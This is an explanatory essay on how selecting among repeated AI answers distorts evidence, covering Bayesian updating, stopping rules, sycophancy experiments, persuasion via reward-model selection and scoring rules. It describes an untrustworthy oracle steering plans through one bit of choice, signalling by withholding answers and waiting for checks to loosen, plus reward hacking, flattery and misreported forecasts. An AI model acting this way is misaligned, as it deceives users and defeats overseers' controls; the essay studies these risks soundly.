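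Correlation between draws can sometimes help the selector. If the oracle avoided repeating itself, the chance of seeing the wanted answer could be higher than with independent draws. As long as each draw taken alone had probability p of giving that answer, the chance over N draws still couldn't exceed Np, because that limit comes from adding the individual probabilities, which doesn't require independence.

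People also cannot select an answer that the oracle never gives. If p is zero, the formula gives zero for every N. A tiny p has almost the same effect in practice, since at one in a trillion even a billion draws give only a 0.1% chance. Beirami and colleagues calculated the divergence for a distribution with five answers, where the most liked answer had a probability of one in 10,000. The divergence soon levelled off, and the most liked answer made a difference only at around 10,000 draws. A selector who stopped after 100 draws would probably never see it.

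### What one bit can do

An oracle with goals of its own could also select among answers. Fischer (2024), in the LessWrong post *How to safely use an optimizer*, describes a powerful but untrustworthy oracle that returns answers meeting the user's stated requirements, but may prefer one that also serves another purpose. To leave the oracle almost no choice, Fischer proposes that the user pick a random hash function, which assigns every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, and accept only answers with the number 0.

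Suppose a trillion answers would satisfy the user and 1,000 of them are dangerous. If m is 100 billion, about ten satisfactory answers pass the test on average. The chance that any dangerous one passes is at most 1,000 divided by 100 billion, or one in 100 million. If only one answer passes, the result is close to a uniform random choice among all the satisfactory answers, which Fischer compares to quantilization. If two pass, the oracle can choose between them, which gives it one bit of selection.

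The commenters disagreed about how much harm one bit could do. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, argued that dangerous answers aren't rare, because a plan can be unsafe because of what it leaves out. In Gwern's scenario, a user asks for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan needs a database. Two reputable products would work, but one has a default password that users forget to change. The oracle picks that one. This single binary choice makes a leak almost certain, and outsiders soon copy the oracle itself from the unprotected backups.

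Another commenter objected that Gwern had picked an important bit, not a random one. Under Fischer's scheme, the oracle can only choose between two complete plans that happened to pass the test, so it can't set a particular detail at will. If half of all satisfactory plans use the leaky database, the oracle's choice can raise the chance of getting one that does from 50% to 75%. Gwern also imagined that the user would ask dozens of times and find the same database in every plan. For 24 independent plans, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 17 million, so producing it on purpose takes 24 bits.

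The objection is correct about the counting, but Gwern's main point still holds. The user in this example ran a 50% risk of a leak before the oracle chose anything, and 75% is a good deal worse. Even with perfect foresight, an oracle choosing between two answers can at most double the chance that a random pick between them would have carried. That is a large increase if the chance was 50% and a very small one if it was one in a billion. The same limit applies to a commenter's speculation that, depending on how chaos and quantum randomness work, one bit of malicious choice might substantially raise the chance of doom.

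Fischer replied to Gwern that ordinary security lapses are easier to prevent than sabotage by a superintelligence, for instance by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway. Here they disagree about how careful people will be, which a calculation in bits can't settle.

A commenter named Lucius pointed out that the oracle can also choose whether to answer, which lets it send one bit per query. About 8,000 queries would let it send a kilobyte, which Lucius thought might be enough to take over the world. Fischer agreed and added that the danger grows if users ask many questions or relax the random test too far. A user who gets no answer may be tempted to lower m and try again. If the user keeps doing this, the oracle could stay silent until m is low enough for a dangerous answer to pass.

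## What a selected answer is worth as evidence

The calculations so far apply to people who take a reported answer at face value. Someone who knows how the selector got the answer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to allow for that. The rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

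Suppose a gallery hopes to sell a painting as a Vermeer, and a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is genuine. An oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.8 if the painting is genuine and 0.2 if it is a fake, and repeated answers are independent. If the gallery asks once and reports a "yes", the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the buyer's odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

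Now suppose the gallery asks up to ten times and reports a "yes" as soon as it gets one. With a genuine painting it is almost certain to succeed. With a fake it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.12, and a buyer who knows the procedure should move from 50% to 53%. The value of a "yes" falls quickly as the gallery gets more tries:

| Tries allowed | Belief after a reported "yes" |
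|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 50.3% |

The buyer would learn far more from ten "no" answers in a row. Each "no" divides the odds by 4, so ten of them leave odds of about one in a million. But only 11% of fakes get "no" all ten times.

If the gallery asks ten times, gets three yeses and seven nos, and hands over the full record, the buyer can multiply the odds by 4³/4⁷, or 1/256, which lowers the belief to 0.4%. If the gallery shows only the three yeses, all of them genuine, and the buyer assumes there were no other answers, the odds become 64:1 and the belief rises to 98.5%.

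### How the answer reached the buyer

The buyer hears the same "yes" whether it justifies 80% confidence or 53%. The right level of confidence depends on the procedure that produced the report, so the procedure is part of the evidence.

The Monty Hall problem is another example. A car is behind one of three doors, and there are goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 3, reveals a goat, and offers a switch to door 2. The chance that switching wins depends on the host's rule, even though the contestant sees the same thing under each rule. Suppose the host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, choosing at random when both remaining doors hide one. He then opens door 3 half the time when the car is behind door 1 and every time when it is behind door 2, so switching wins with probability 2/3. If he instead forgot where the car was and opened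 door 2 or 3 at random, he was equally likely to reveal a goat behind door 3 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so switching wins half the time. If he offers the switch only to contestants who have already picked the car, switching always loses.

The statistician Glenn Shafer has made this a general requirement. According to Aldrich, Dawid and Denoeux (2022), he holds that a conditional probability has a clear meaning only if there is a well-defined protocol for how new information arrives. The protocol is a tree with a branch for everything a person might learn at each stage. Shafer (2022) quotes the statisticians Gong and Meng, who observe that the classic puzzles imply a complete set of joint probabilities but specify only some of them. For example, the usual telling of Monty Hall omits how the host chooses a door. The same kind of information is missing when a gallery announces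 that "the oracle said yes" without saying how many times it was prepared to ask.

### Choosing when to stop

Suppose the gallery publishes every answer but decides as it goes along when to stop. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this matters.

The rule for when to stop matters to anyone who uses p-values, because a p-value depends on what else could have happened. Suppose the woman who says she can predict coin tosses gets nine right and three wrong. If she planned to make twelve calls, the p-value is 0.073. If she planned to stop at her third mistake, it is 0.033. The calls and tosses are the same, but the result is significant at the 0.05 level only under the second plan. A researcher could also recalculate the p-value after every toss and stop once it drops below 0.05. Critics call this reasoning to a foregone conclusion, because the p-value will eventually drop that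 low even if nobody can predict the tosses.

The likelihood principle implies that the plan is irrelevant. It holds that the evidence in the data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes them, up to a common factor. Switching between the woman's two plans multiplies the probability of her record by the same number however gifted she is, so that number cancels out of every likelihood ratio. The preprint *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* likewise argues that the decision to stop collecting data should not affect how people update their beliefs.

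The painting example shows why the principle is more reasonable than it sounds. Suppose the gallery keeps asking until the yeses outnumber the nos by one, then publishes the whole record. The record multiplies the odds by 4, so a buyer who ignores the stopping rule puts the probability that the painting is genuine at 80%. A buyer who considers the rule knows that a genuine painting always reaches this point eventually, while a fake reaches it with probability 1/4. The likelihood ratio is again 4, so this buyer also arrives at 80%. Asking repeatedly raises the chance that a fake is rated at 80% from 20%, the chance with a single question, to 25%. If the gallery instead had ten tries and hid the nos, a buyer who took the reported "yes" at face value would give a fake that rating 89% of the time.

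The general limit comes from the French mathematician Jean Ville. Slides from a 2008 summer school of SIPTA, a society that studies imprecise probability, present his idea as a game. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and buys tickets at prices set by a forecaster, trying to get rich without risking debt. By Ville's inequality, if the prices are fair, the chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches c units is at most 1/c. The likelihood ratio for a fake painting behaves like this money. It starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by 4 with probability 0.2 or divides it by 4 with probability 0.8, so on average it stays the same: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.

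To move the buyer from 50% to 95%, the gallery needs a likelihood ratio of at least 19. Ville's inequality limits the chance of reaching that with a fake to 1/19, or 5.3%, however many times the gallery asks and whenever it stops. Since the ratio here moves in powers of 4, the gallery needs 64, and a fake reaches that only 1.6% of the time. If the gallery can hide the nos from a trusting buyer, it just has to wait for three yeses. With a fake, that takes 15 tries on average and always works eventually.

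In 1996 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld set out conditions under which nobody can lead a Bayesian to a foregone conclusion. The main reason is that the probability a coherent person now gives a claim equals the average of the probabilities they expect to give it later. Someone who now gives a claim a 1% probability must therefore expect at most about a 1% chance (0.01/0.95) that a complete record will ever bring them to 95%. This protection depends on the ordinary rules of probability, and it can fail for a statistician who uses an "improper" prior, such as one that treats every number from minus infinity to infinity as equally plausible.

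The protection is also only an average over the reader's prior. Suppose a drug's true effect is slightly below zero, and the reader's prior made an effect that small very unlikely. An experimenter who keeps collecting data and publishes all of it is then almost certain to convince the reader, at some point, that the effect is positive. Bayesians reply that such cases are rare according to the reader's own prior. That is a fair reply if the reader trusts the prior, but it doesn't help a regulator much, who must deal with other people's priors.

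The two sides are partly answering different questions. A buyer who wants to know about one painting can work from the complete record. An auction house that wants to pass no more than 5% of fakes needs to know how its rule performs over many fakes, and a p-value calculated as if the number of questions had been fixed in advance doesn't measure that. Both can use a threshold based on Ville's inequality. The dispute concerns only complete records. When the gallery hides answers, even a strict believer in the likelihood principle must ask how probable the report was, which depends on how the gallery chose what to report.

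### Repeated answers from one model

Assuming that the answers are independent makes the oracle look more reliable than it is. It treats each new answer as having a fresh 80% chance of being right about this painting, as if the gallery had hired another expert. But a language model that answers the same question again has the same training and is given the same photograph. Repeating the question gives a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but the answer it favors may still be wrong.

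Suppose the oracle has a usual answer for each painting, which it gives 90% of the time, and the usual answer is correct for 87.5% of paintings. A single answer is still right 80% of the time (0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1). But even from a thousand answers, the buyer can only learn which answer is usual, so no number of yeses can raise the buyer's belief above 87.5%. Three yeses and seven nos lower it to about 12.5%, whereas they would lower it to 0.4% if the answers were independent.

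The selected "yes" is slightly stronger evidence in this case. After up to ten tries it supports a belief of 58% instead of 53%, because the gallery is less likely to get a "yes" about a fake if the oracle usually answers "no" about it. If the oracle always gave the same answer about a given painting, a "yes" would support the full 80% however often the gallery asked, and repeated "yes" answers would add nothing to the first.

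A buyer who wants to know more about the painting needs a source with different errors, such as a chemical analysis of the pigments.

### What a missing answer means

A buyer who knows that the gallery asked ten times may not need to demand the full record. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can verify what he reports. A buyer who can tell that something is missing should assume that it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, is the other standard source for this argument.

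Economists call the process unravelling. A gallery with ten yeses out of ten shows them all. A gallery with nine shows all nine so that the buyer doesn't mistake it for one with eight. The same reasoning applies to a gallery with eight, and so on down, so a gallery that shows nothing must have had no yeses. If the buyer knows that N is 10 and sees three yeses, they can therefore infer that the other seven answers were nos, and their belief falls to 0.4% even though the gallery never mentioned a "no".

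The argument fails when the buyer doesn't know N. Suppose half of all galleries ask once, the other half ask up to ten times, and the buyer can't tell them apart. The buyer hears a "yes" with probability of about 0.9 for a genuine painting and 0.55 for a fake, so a "yes" should make the buyer 62% confident that the painting is genuine. This benefits the persistent galleries, whose "yes" justifies only 53% confidence, at the expense of those that asked once, whose "yes" justifies 80%. A gallery that asked once would like to prove it, but it can't show that there were no other answers, and an oracle without memory can't confirm the number.

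Silence is also less damaging when the buyer doesn't know whether the seller has any evidence. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test of a product is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, so the buyer can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. If half of all products are good and half of all tests are inconclusive, a silent seller's product is good with probability 1/3. If every test were conclusive, that probability would be zero. The paper finds that sellers in this position always withhold some information.

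Unravelling therefore requires a sceptical audience, verifiable answers, and a known number of questions. Conversations with a chatbot usually don't meet the last condition, because asking again takes almost no effort and leaves no public record.

### When the best of several is good evidence

A buyer who knows N can sometimes learn more from a selected answer than from a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees n random observations with one who sees the n highest out of a larger number, k. Which evaluator learns more depends on the shape of the error distribution.

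Suppose the gallery asks the oracle what the painting is worth, and the answers scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100,000. The highest of ten answers is about $154,000 too high on average, but a buyer who knows this can subtract that amount. The remaining error has a standard deviation of $59,000, so the highest of ten is better evidence than one answer chosen at random. The highest answer varies less than a single answer because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly.

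If the errors instead follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, selection makes the answer less informative. When a single answer has a standard deviation of $100,000, the highest of ten has one of about $124,000. With Gumbel errors, an intermediate case, selection shifts the answers upwards but leaves the spread unchanged, so the evaluator neither gains nor loses. Di Tillio and colleagues also show that, as k grows without limit, a single selected answer eventually reveals the true value exactly if the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors are exponential, the spread settles at a fixed level above zero.

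These results help the buyer less than they might seem to. The average of all ten answers would have an error of only $32,000, so the gallery that shows only one is still withholding useful information. No amount of selection would remove an error that all the answers share. A buyer who doesn't know about the selection overpays by $154,000 on average.

The form of selection also matters. If the gallery asks until some answer exceeds $1 million and shows that answer, the buyer sees a figure a little above $1 million for a wide range of true values. Di Tillio and colleagues call this truncation and find that it harms the evaluator even when the errors follow a bell curve. Yes-or-no answers have a similar limit, since no answer can be better than "yes". Someone who judges the painting from one random answer is right 80% of the time, compared with 55% for someone who judges it from whether the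 gallery got a "yes" in ten tries.

The French *agrégation*, an exam that qualifies teachers, deliberately lets candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. Examiners may learn either more or less about a candidate this way than from a random subject, depending on how candidates' performances vary.

Di Tillio and colleagues also consider a sender who chooses k in secret. In equilibrium, the evaluator works out k from the sender's costs and incentives, so the hidden tries don't mislead the evaluator. When tries cost little and the errors follow a bell curve, the evaluator can even do better by insisting on one selected result than by paying to read them all. This is an argument for accepting a selected answer, but it requires the evaluator to know the sender's costs and motives. The gallery's costs are easy to guess when a query is nearly free, but it is much harder to guess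 whether the owner asked forty times.

### Sharing other people's honest results

The selector doesn't have to ask any questions if other people have already produced many answers. In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet on smoking and health that emphasised research favourable to the industry. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner model this selective sharing of real results in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018).

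In the model, treatment A works half the time and treatment B works slightly more often, but nobody knows this at first. Each scientist tests whichever treatment they currently favour and shares the results with colleagues. Policy makers start out sceptical of B and listen to some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who passes on every result that makes B look worse than A. These results are all real, and the propagandist doesn't influence the scientists. In many simulations, the scientists became more than 99% sure that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse.

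The propagandist depends on honest studies that point the wrong way by chance. If B works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, 26% of studies will record fewer than five successes. With 1,000 patients, less than 0.1% will record fewer than 500. Weatherall and colleagues accordingly find that larger studies and larger effects protect policy makers, as does listening to more scientists. But if policy makers listen to a fixed number of scientists, a larger scientific community often leaves them less protected, because it gives the propagandist more misleading results to share.

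Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run studies and suppress the unwelcome ones. If the propagandist can afford 1,000 patients, a single large study would almost certainly favour B, but 1,000 studies of one patient each would yield about 450 in which B fails, and the propagandist can publish only those. An oracle user with a fixed budget has the same incentive to ask for many quick answers instead of a few thorough ones.

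Journalists can unintentionally produce a weaker version of this effect. When a journalist in the model reported one study for each side in every round, policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when they saw two random studies.

The policy makers whom Weatherall and colleagues describe as rational are rational only in a narrow sense, because they apply Bayes' rule to each result but treat the propagandist's collection as if it were a random sample. A policy maker who knew the propagandist's selection rule and the total number of studies could learn the truth from the collection by counting what was missing, as Milgrom's buyer does. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people might adjust for filtered evidence, but warn that some sensible-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

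The policy makers in the main model can also count a study twice, once when they hear it from a scientist and again when the propagandist repeats it. When the researchers prevented this, the propagandist had less influence, but the pattern remained. Readers of chatbot transcripts can easily double count too, because ten answers from one model look like ten opinions.

### Choosing among honest researchers

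A selector can also act one stage earlier, by choosing who produces results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) gives an example from heart medicine. Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so many cardiologists in the 1980s expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. Researchers disagreed about how to test this. A group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good.

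Drug companies funded Morganroth and researchers who used similar methods. These researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard. When Roger Winkle, another early enthusiast, found signs of deadly side effects, companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989, results from a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

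Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid for the work, and some industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies biased the field without having to corrupt anyone. In their simulations, 20 researchers sincerely follow their own data, but their methods differ, and some methods make an inferior drug look better than no treatment. A company gives extra resources to researchers whose methods favour the drug. Those researchers run more trials and train more newcomers, who inherit their methods. Even modest funding makes the community much less likely to reach the right conclusion. If all the researchers use the same method, the company can't select for a favourable one, so its money has no such effect.

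The same thing could happen with oracles. Suppose a drug company tries several AI models, each of which weighs medical evidence in a fixed way and answers honestly, and subscribes to the one that rates its products most favorably. It can then ask every question once and publish every answer. A reader who checks for missing answers will find none, because the company made its selection when it chose the model. If many companies do this, their subscriptions will also help the developers of the most favorable models grow.

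Independent funding may not solve the problem. When Holman and Bruner added a public agency that supported the most productive researchers, the community became less reliable, because industry money had helped its recipients qualify. The agency helped only when it ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity.

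## When the answer people like is not the accurate one

People who draw several answers from an oracle usually can't tell which is the most accurate, so they keep the one that seems best. An answer may seem good because it is right, or because it is confident, flattering or long. Users tend to prefer long answers to concise ones, for example, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). A simple model splits the selector's liking for an answer into two parts:

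u(a) = accuracy + appeal.

Suppose the selector's score for an answer is the sum of its accuracy and its appeal, where appeal covers everything else the selector responds to. Suppose also that both are measured from their averages, follow bell curves across the oracle's answers, and don't predict each other. On average, each then contributes to a high score in proportion to its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. The expected accuracy of the kept answer is therefore the expected highest score multiplied by accuracy's share of the total variance.

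Suppose a patient asks an oracle 100 times to summarise a medical study and keeps the summary they like most. Suppose also that how much they like a summary is the sum of its accuracy and its appeal, which vary independently on bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The sum then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept summary's total is on average 3.55 above the mean. Accuracy supplies half the variance and so half of this gain, which makes the kept summary on average 1.77 standard deviations more accurate than a typical one. If the patient could judge accuracy alone, the average gain in accuracy would be 2.51 standard deviations.

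If appeal has three times the standard deviation of accuracy, it has nine times the variance, and accuracy's share of the score's variance falls to a tenth. The expected highest score rises to 7.93, but the kept summary is only 0.79 standard deviations more accurate than average. A patient who could choose by accuracy alone would gain slightly more, 0.85 standard deviations, from just three summaries.

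### The optimizer's curse

In the first case, a patient who mistakes liking for accuracy expects a summary 3.55 standard deviations better than average and gets one that is 1.77 better. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this kind of disappointment its name. It happens when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its value has been overestimated.

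With three equally good options and estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error. Repeated answers to one question are often about equally good, which is when the shortfall is largest.

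The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. The patient who halves 3.55 gets the correct expectation of 1.77. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates from the data how much to shrink. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking changes what the patient expects but not which summary ranks first. If one model writes more charmingly than another without being more accurate, its scores need more shrinking, and the ranking may change. But most people don't know how much of their liking is due to charm, and the patient would need to know this to make the correction.

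### When appeal and accuracy conflict

So far, selection has improved accuracy on average, because appeal only diluted it. The result can be worse when accurate answers tend to be less appealing, as with an honest description of a house with a damp cellar. If r is the correlation between accuracy and appeal, the kept answer is less accurate than a random one whenever r is below

−(standard deviation of accuracy) / (standard deviation of appeal).

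When appeal is three times as variable as accuracy, selection lowers accuracy on average if the correlation between them is below −1/3. At −0.5, the favourite of 100 summaries is on average 0.47 standard deviations less accurate than a summary picked at random. When appeal and accuracy are equally variable, selection can't lower average accuracy in this model, though a correlation of −0.5 reduces the gain from 1.77 standard deviations, its value at zero correlation, to 1.25.

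The table gives the expected accuracy of the kept answer, in standard deviations above or below a typical answer:

| Draws | Accuracy alone | Appeal equally variable | Appeal three times as variable | Same, with correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

In each column, more draws keep pushing accuracy in the same direction. Experiments with language models often find instead that quality rises with the number of draws and then falls. The selector in these experiments is a reward model, a program trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this rise and fall for ordinary best-of-N.

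Rare, very appealing mistakes could produce the pattern. Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary answers perfectly by accuracy, but one answer in 1,000 contains an impressive invented source. The model always ranks such an answer first, although it is five standard deviations less accurate than average. With ten draws, an invented source rarely appears, and the kept answer is on average 1.5 standard deviations more accurate than a random one. This gain peaks at about 50 draws and is 1.8 standard deviations at 100. With 1,000 draws, an invented source appears 63% of the time, and the kept answer is on average 2.0 standard deviations less accurate than a random one.

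*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too hard on an imperfect score must eventually lower true quality, and proposes tuning how hard the program selects. *From Curiosity to Caution* starts from the idea that reward models misjudge answers unlike those they were trained on. It makes the selection more pessimistic, and in its experiments quality kept improving as the number of draws grew. Both methods are useful to a developer who wants accurate answers, but someone who enjoys flattery has no reason to use them.

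### How much people like agreement

The best evidence on how users respond to agreeable answers comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 language models, all released by 2025, and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

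The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts, then read a reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to approve of the user's actions and another to disapprove.

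Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher for quality and rated their own likelihood of returning with similar questions about 13% higher. After the live chats, people who had received approval felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more, but approval swayed them about as much as it swayed the other participants.

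The experiments with imagined disputes are more useful for judging accuracy because the forum's verdict provides a rough standard. By that standard, people preferred the wrong reply. In the live chats, nobody knows who was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the story. Some users had presumably behaved well, and they were right to rate that chatbot lower. Each participant also met only one kind of reply, so the experiments measure how much people like approval, not which answer they would pick from a list of forty.

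### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested selection directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to language models that tried to change their minds on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

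For some conversations, the researchers added a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the average shift by 2.32 points for the open-source Llama models. The smaller Llama model's average shift rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o.

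This is the same step-by-step selection that lets a consultant produce an optimistic report one part at a time. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so choosing among 12 replies per turn could make a particular conversation up to 36 million times as likely. The gain was only a couple of points, perhaps because the reward model poorly predicted what would persuade a particular stranger. With commercial models, the gain averaged only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose from.

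Selection for persuasion also reduced the share of the Llama models' factual claims that were accurate, by 2.22 percentage points. Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that 29.7% of claims were inaccurate for the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and selection, against an average of 16.0%.

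The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Persuasive conversations contained more factual claims of every kind, and once the researchers accounted for the total number, extra inaccurate claims had no detectable benefit. When they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. In terms of the simple model, the appeal came from the quantity of information, and accuracy fell because the language models made more mistakes when they packed in more claims.

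This is fairly good news about people's judgment. A selector who wants to persuade has little reason to look for falsehoods and would lose little by filtering them out. But the selector has no reason to filter them out either, because the participants didn't penalise the errors.

### When liked answers become training data

Selection effects can build up if developers train the oracle on the answers people kept. Suppose the official who dislikes the ferry asks about the bridge a second time after each "no", and the developer trains the oracle to reproduce the answers the official keeps. The original oracle says "yes" 20% of the time. After one round of training, it says "yes" 36% of the time when asked once. If they repeat the process, the figure rises to 59%, then 83%, then 97%.

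If each round trains the oracle to reproduce the best of N answers, then after k rounds a single answer is as good, by the selector's standard, as the best of N^k answers from the original oracle. Ten rounds with N = 2 are equivalent to picking the best of 1,024 answers. The council could then read the full record of the official's queries and find nothing missing, just as it could if a company had picked a favourable model in advance.

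This calculation assumes perfect imitation and no other influence on training, and real results can be very different. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The models did not become significantly more persuasive, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points. The training examples may have come largely from a stronger model, so the Llama models could have learned to make more accurate claims as well as to imitate its arguments.

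The best-documented case of training on users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Many users' combined ratings of the answers they received helped shape the next version, even if no user asked the same question twice.

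Users' liking for the model also influenced the decision to release it. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good too, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted by Willison, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

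The case doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company also says user feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That fits the simple model, in which how much users like an answer depends on both its accuracy and its appeal. A small weight on users' ratings can improve a language model, while a larger one can start to reward flattery.

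OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies have enough reason to fix the problem, because people return to models that agree with them. OpenAI's withdrawal of a model its test users had liked is some evidence against their view. But the model was flattering enough to attract public ridicule, and OpenAI might have kept a milder version.

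### Forecasts about options nobody tries

An oracle can learn to mislead people even if its training rewards only accuracy. Developers can train an oracle with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives an honest forecast the highest expected score. The logarithmic rule, for example, sets the score to the logarithm of the probability the oracle gave to what happened. This kind of training works for forecasting tomorrow's weather, but it can fail when people use the forecasts to choose what to do, because they see only the outcome of the option they choose.

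*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm that also fits the hospital that wants shorter queues. Timetable A has a 50% chance of shortening them, and timetable B has a 25% chance. The hospital asks the oracle about both and adopts whichever has the higher forecast chance of success.

If the oracle honestly reports that A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 25% chance, the hospital adopts A, and the expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the oracle says that A has only a 20% chance and is honest about B, the hospital adopts B, and the expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, or −0.56. This score is higher because B will probably fail, and a likely failure is easier to predict than an outcome with a 50% chance. Training on this score would therefore favour the false report about A, and nobody would catch the error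 because the hospital would never try A.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a related temptation. A company must choose between solar and wind power, and pays an expert for improving on earlier forecasts. The expert knows that the forecast for solar is much too optimistic and that the one for wind is right. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no improvement. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and the expert is paid for predicting how badly it will do.

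Chen and colleagues prove that a decision maker can get honest forecasts for every option only if each option has some chance of being chosen. The hospital could adopt the less promising timetable 1% of the time and multiply the score by 100 when it does. Each forecast would then count equally on average, so the oracle couldn't improve its expected score by influencing the choice. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to choosing an option at random if it is bad enough. Few hospitals, for example, would pick a dangerous treatment in 1% of cases to keep its forecasts honest.

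The hospital could instead ask for a recommendation and reward the oracle according to how well things turn out. Chen and colleagues show that this can work without random choices, and *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies which scoring rules yield both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast for the recommended option. But the hospital must then put a value on every outcome that matters, including those it hasn't thought of. This approach also loses much of an oracle's appeal, because training now rewards the oracle for the effects of its advice, which LawZero's rules forbid.

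Some decisions avoid the problem because the relevant outcome doesn't depend on the choice. For example, taking an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a way to score recommendations in such cases against the outside event, even if nobody followed them.

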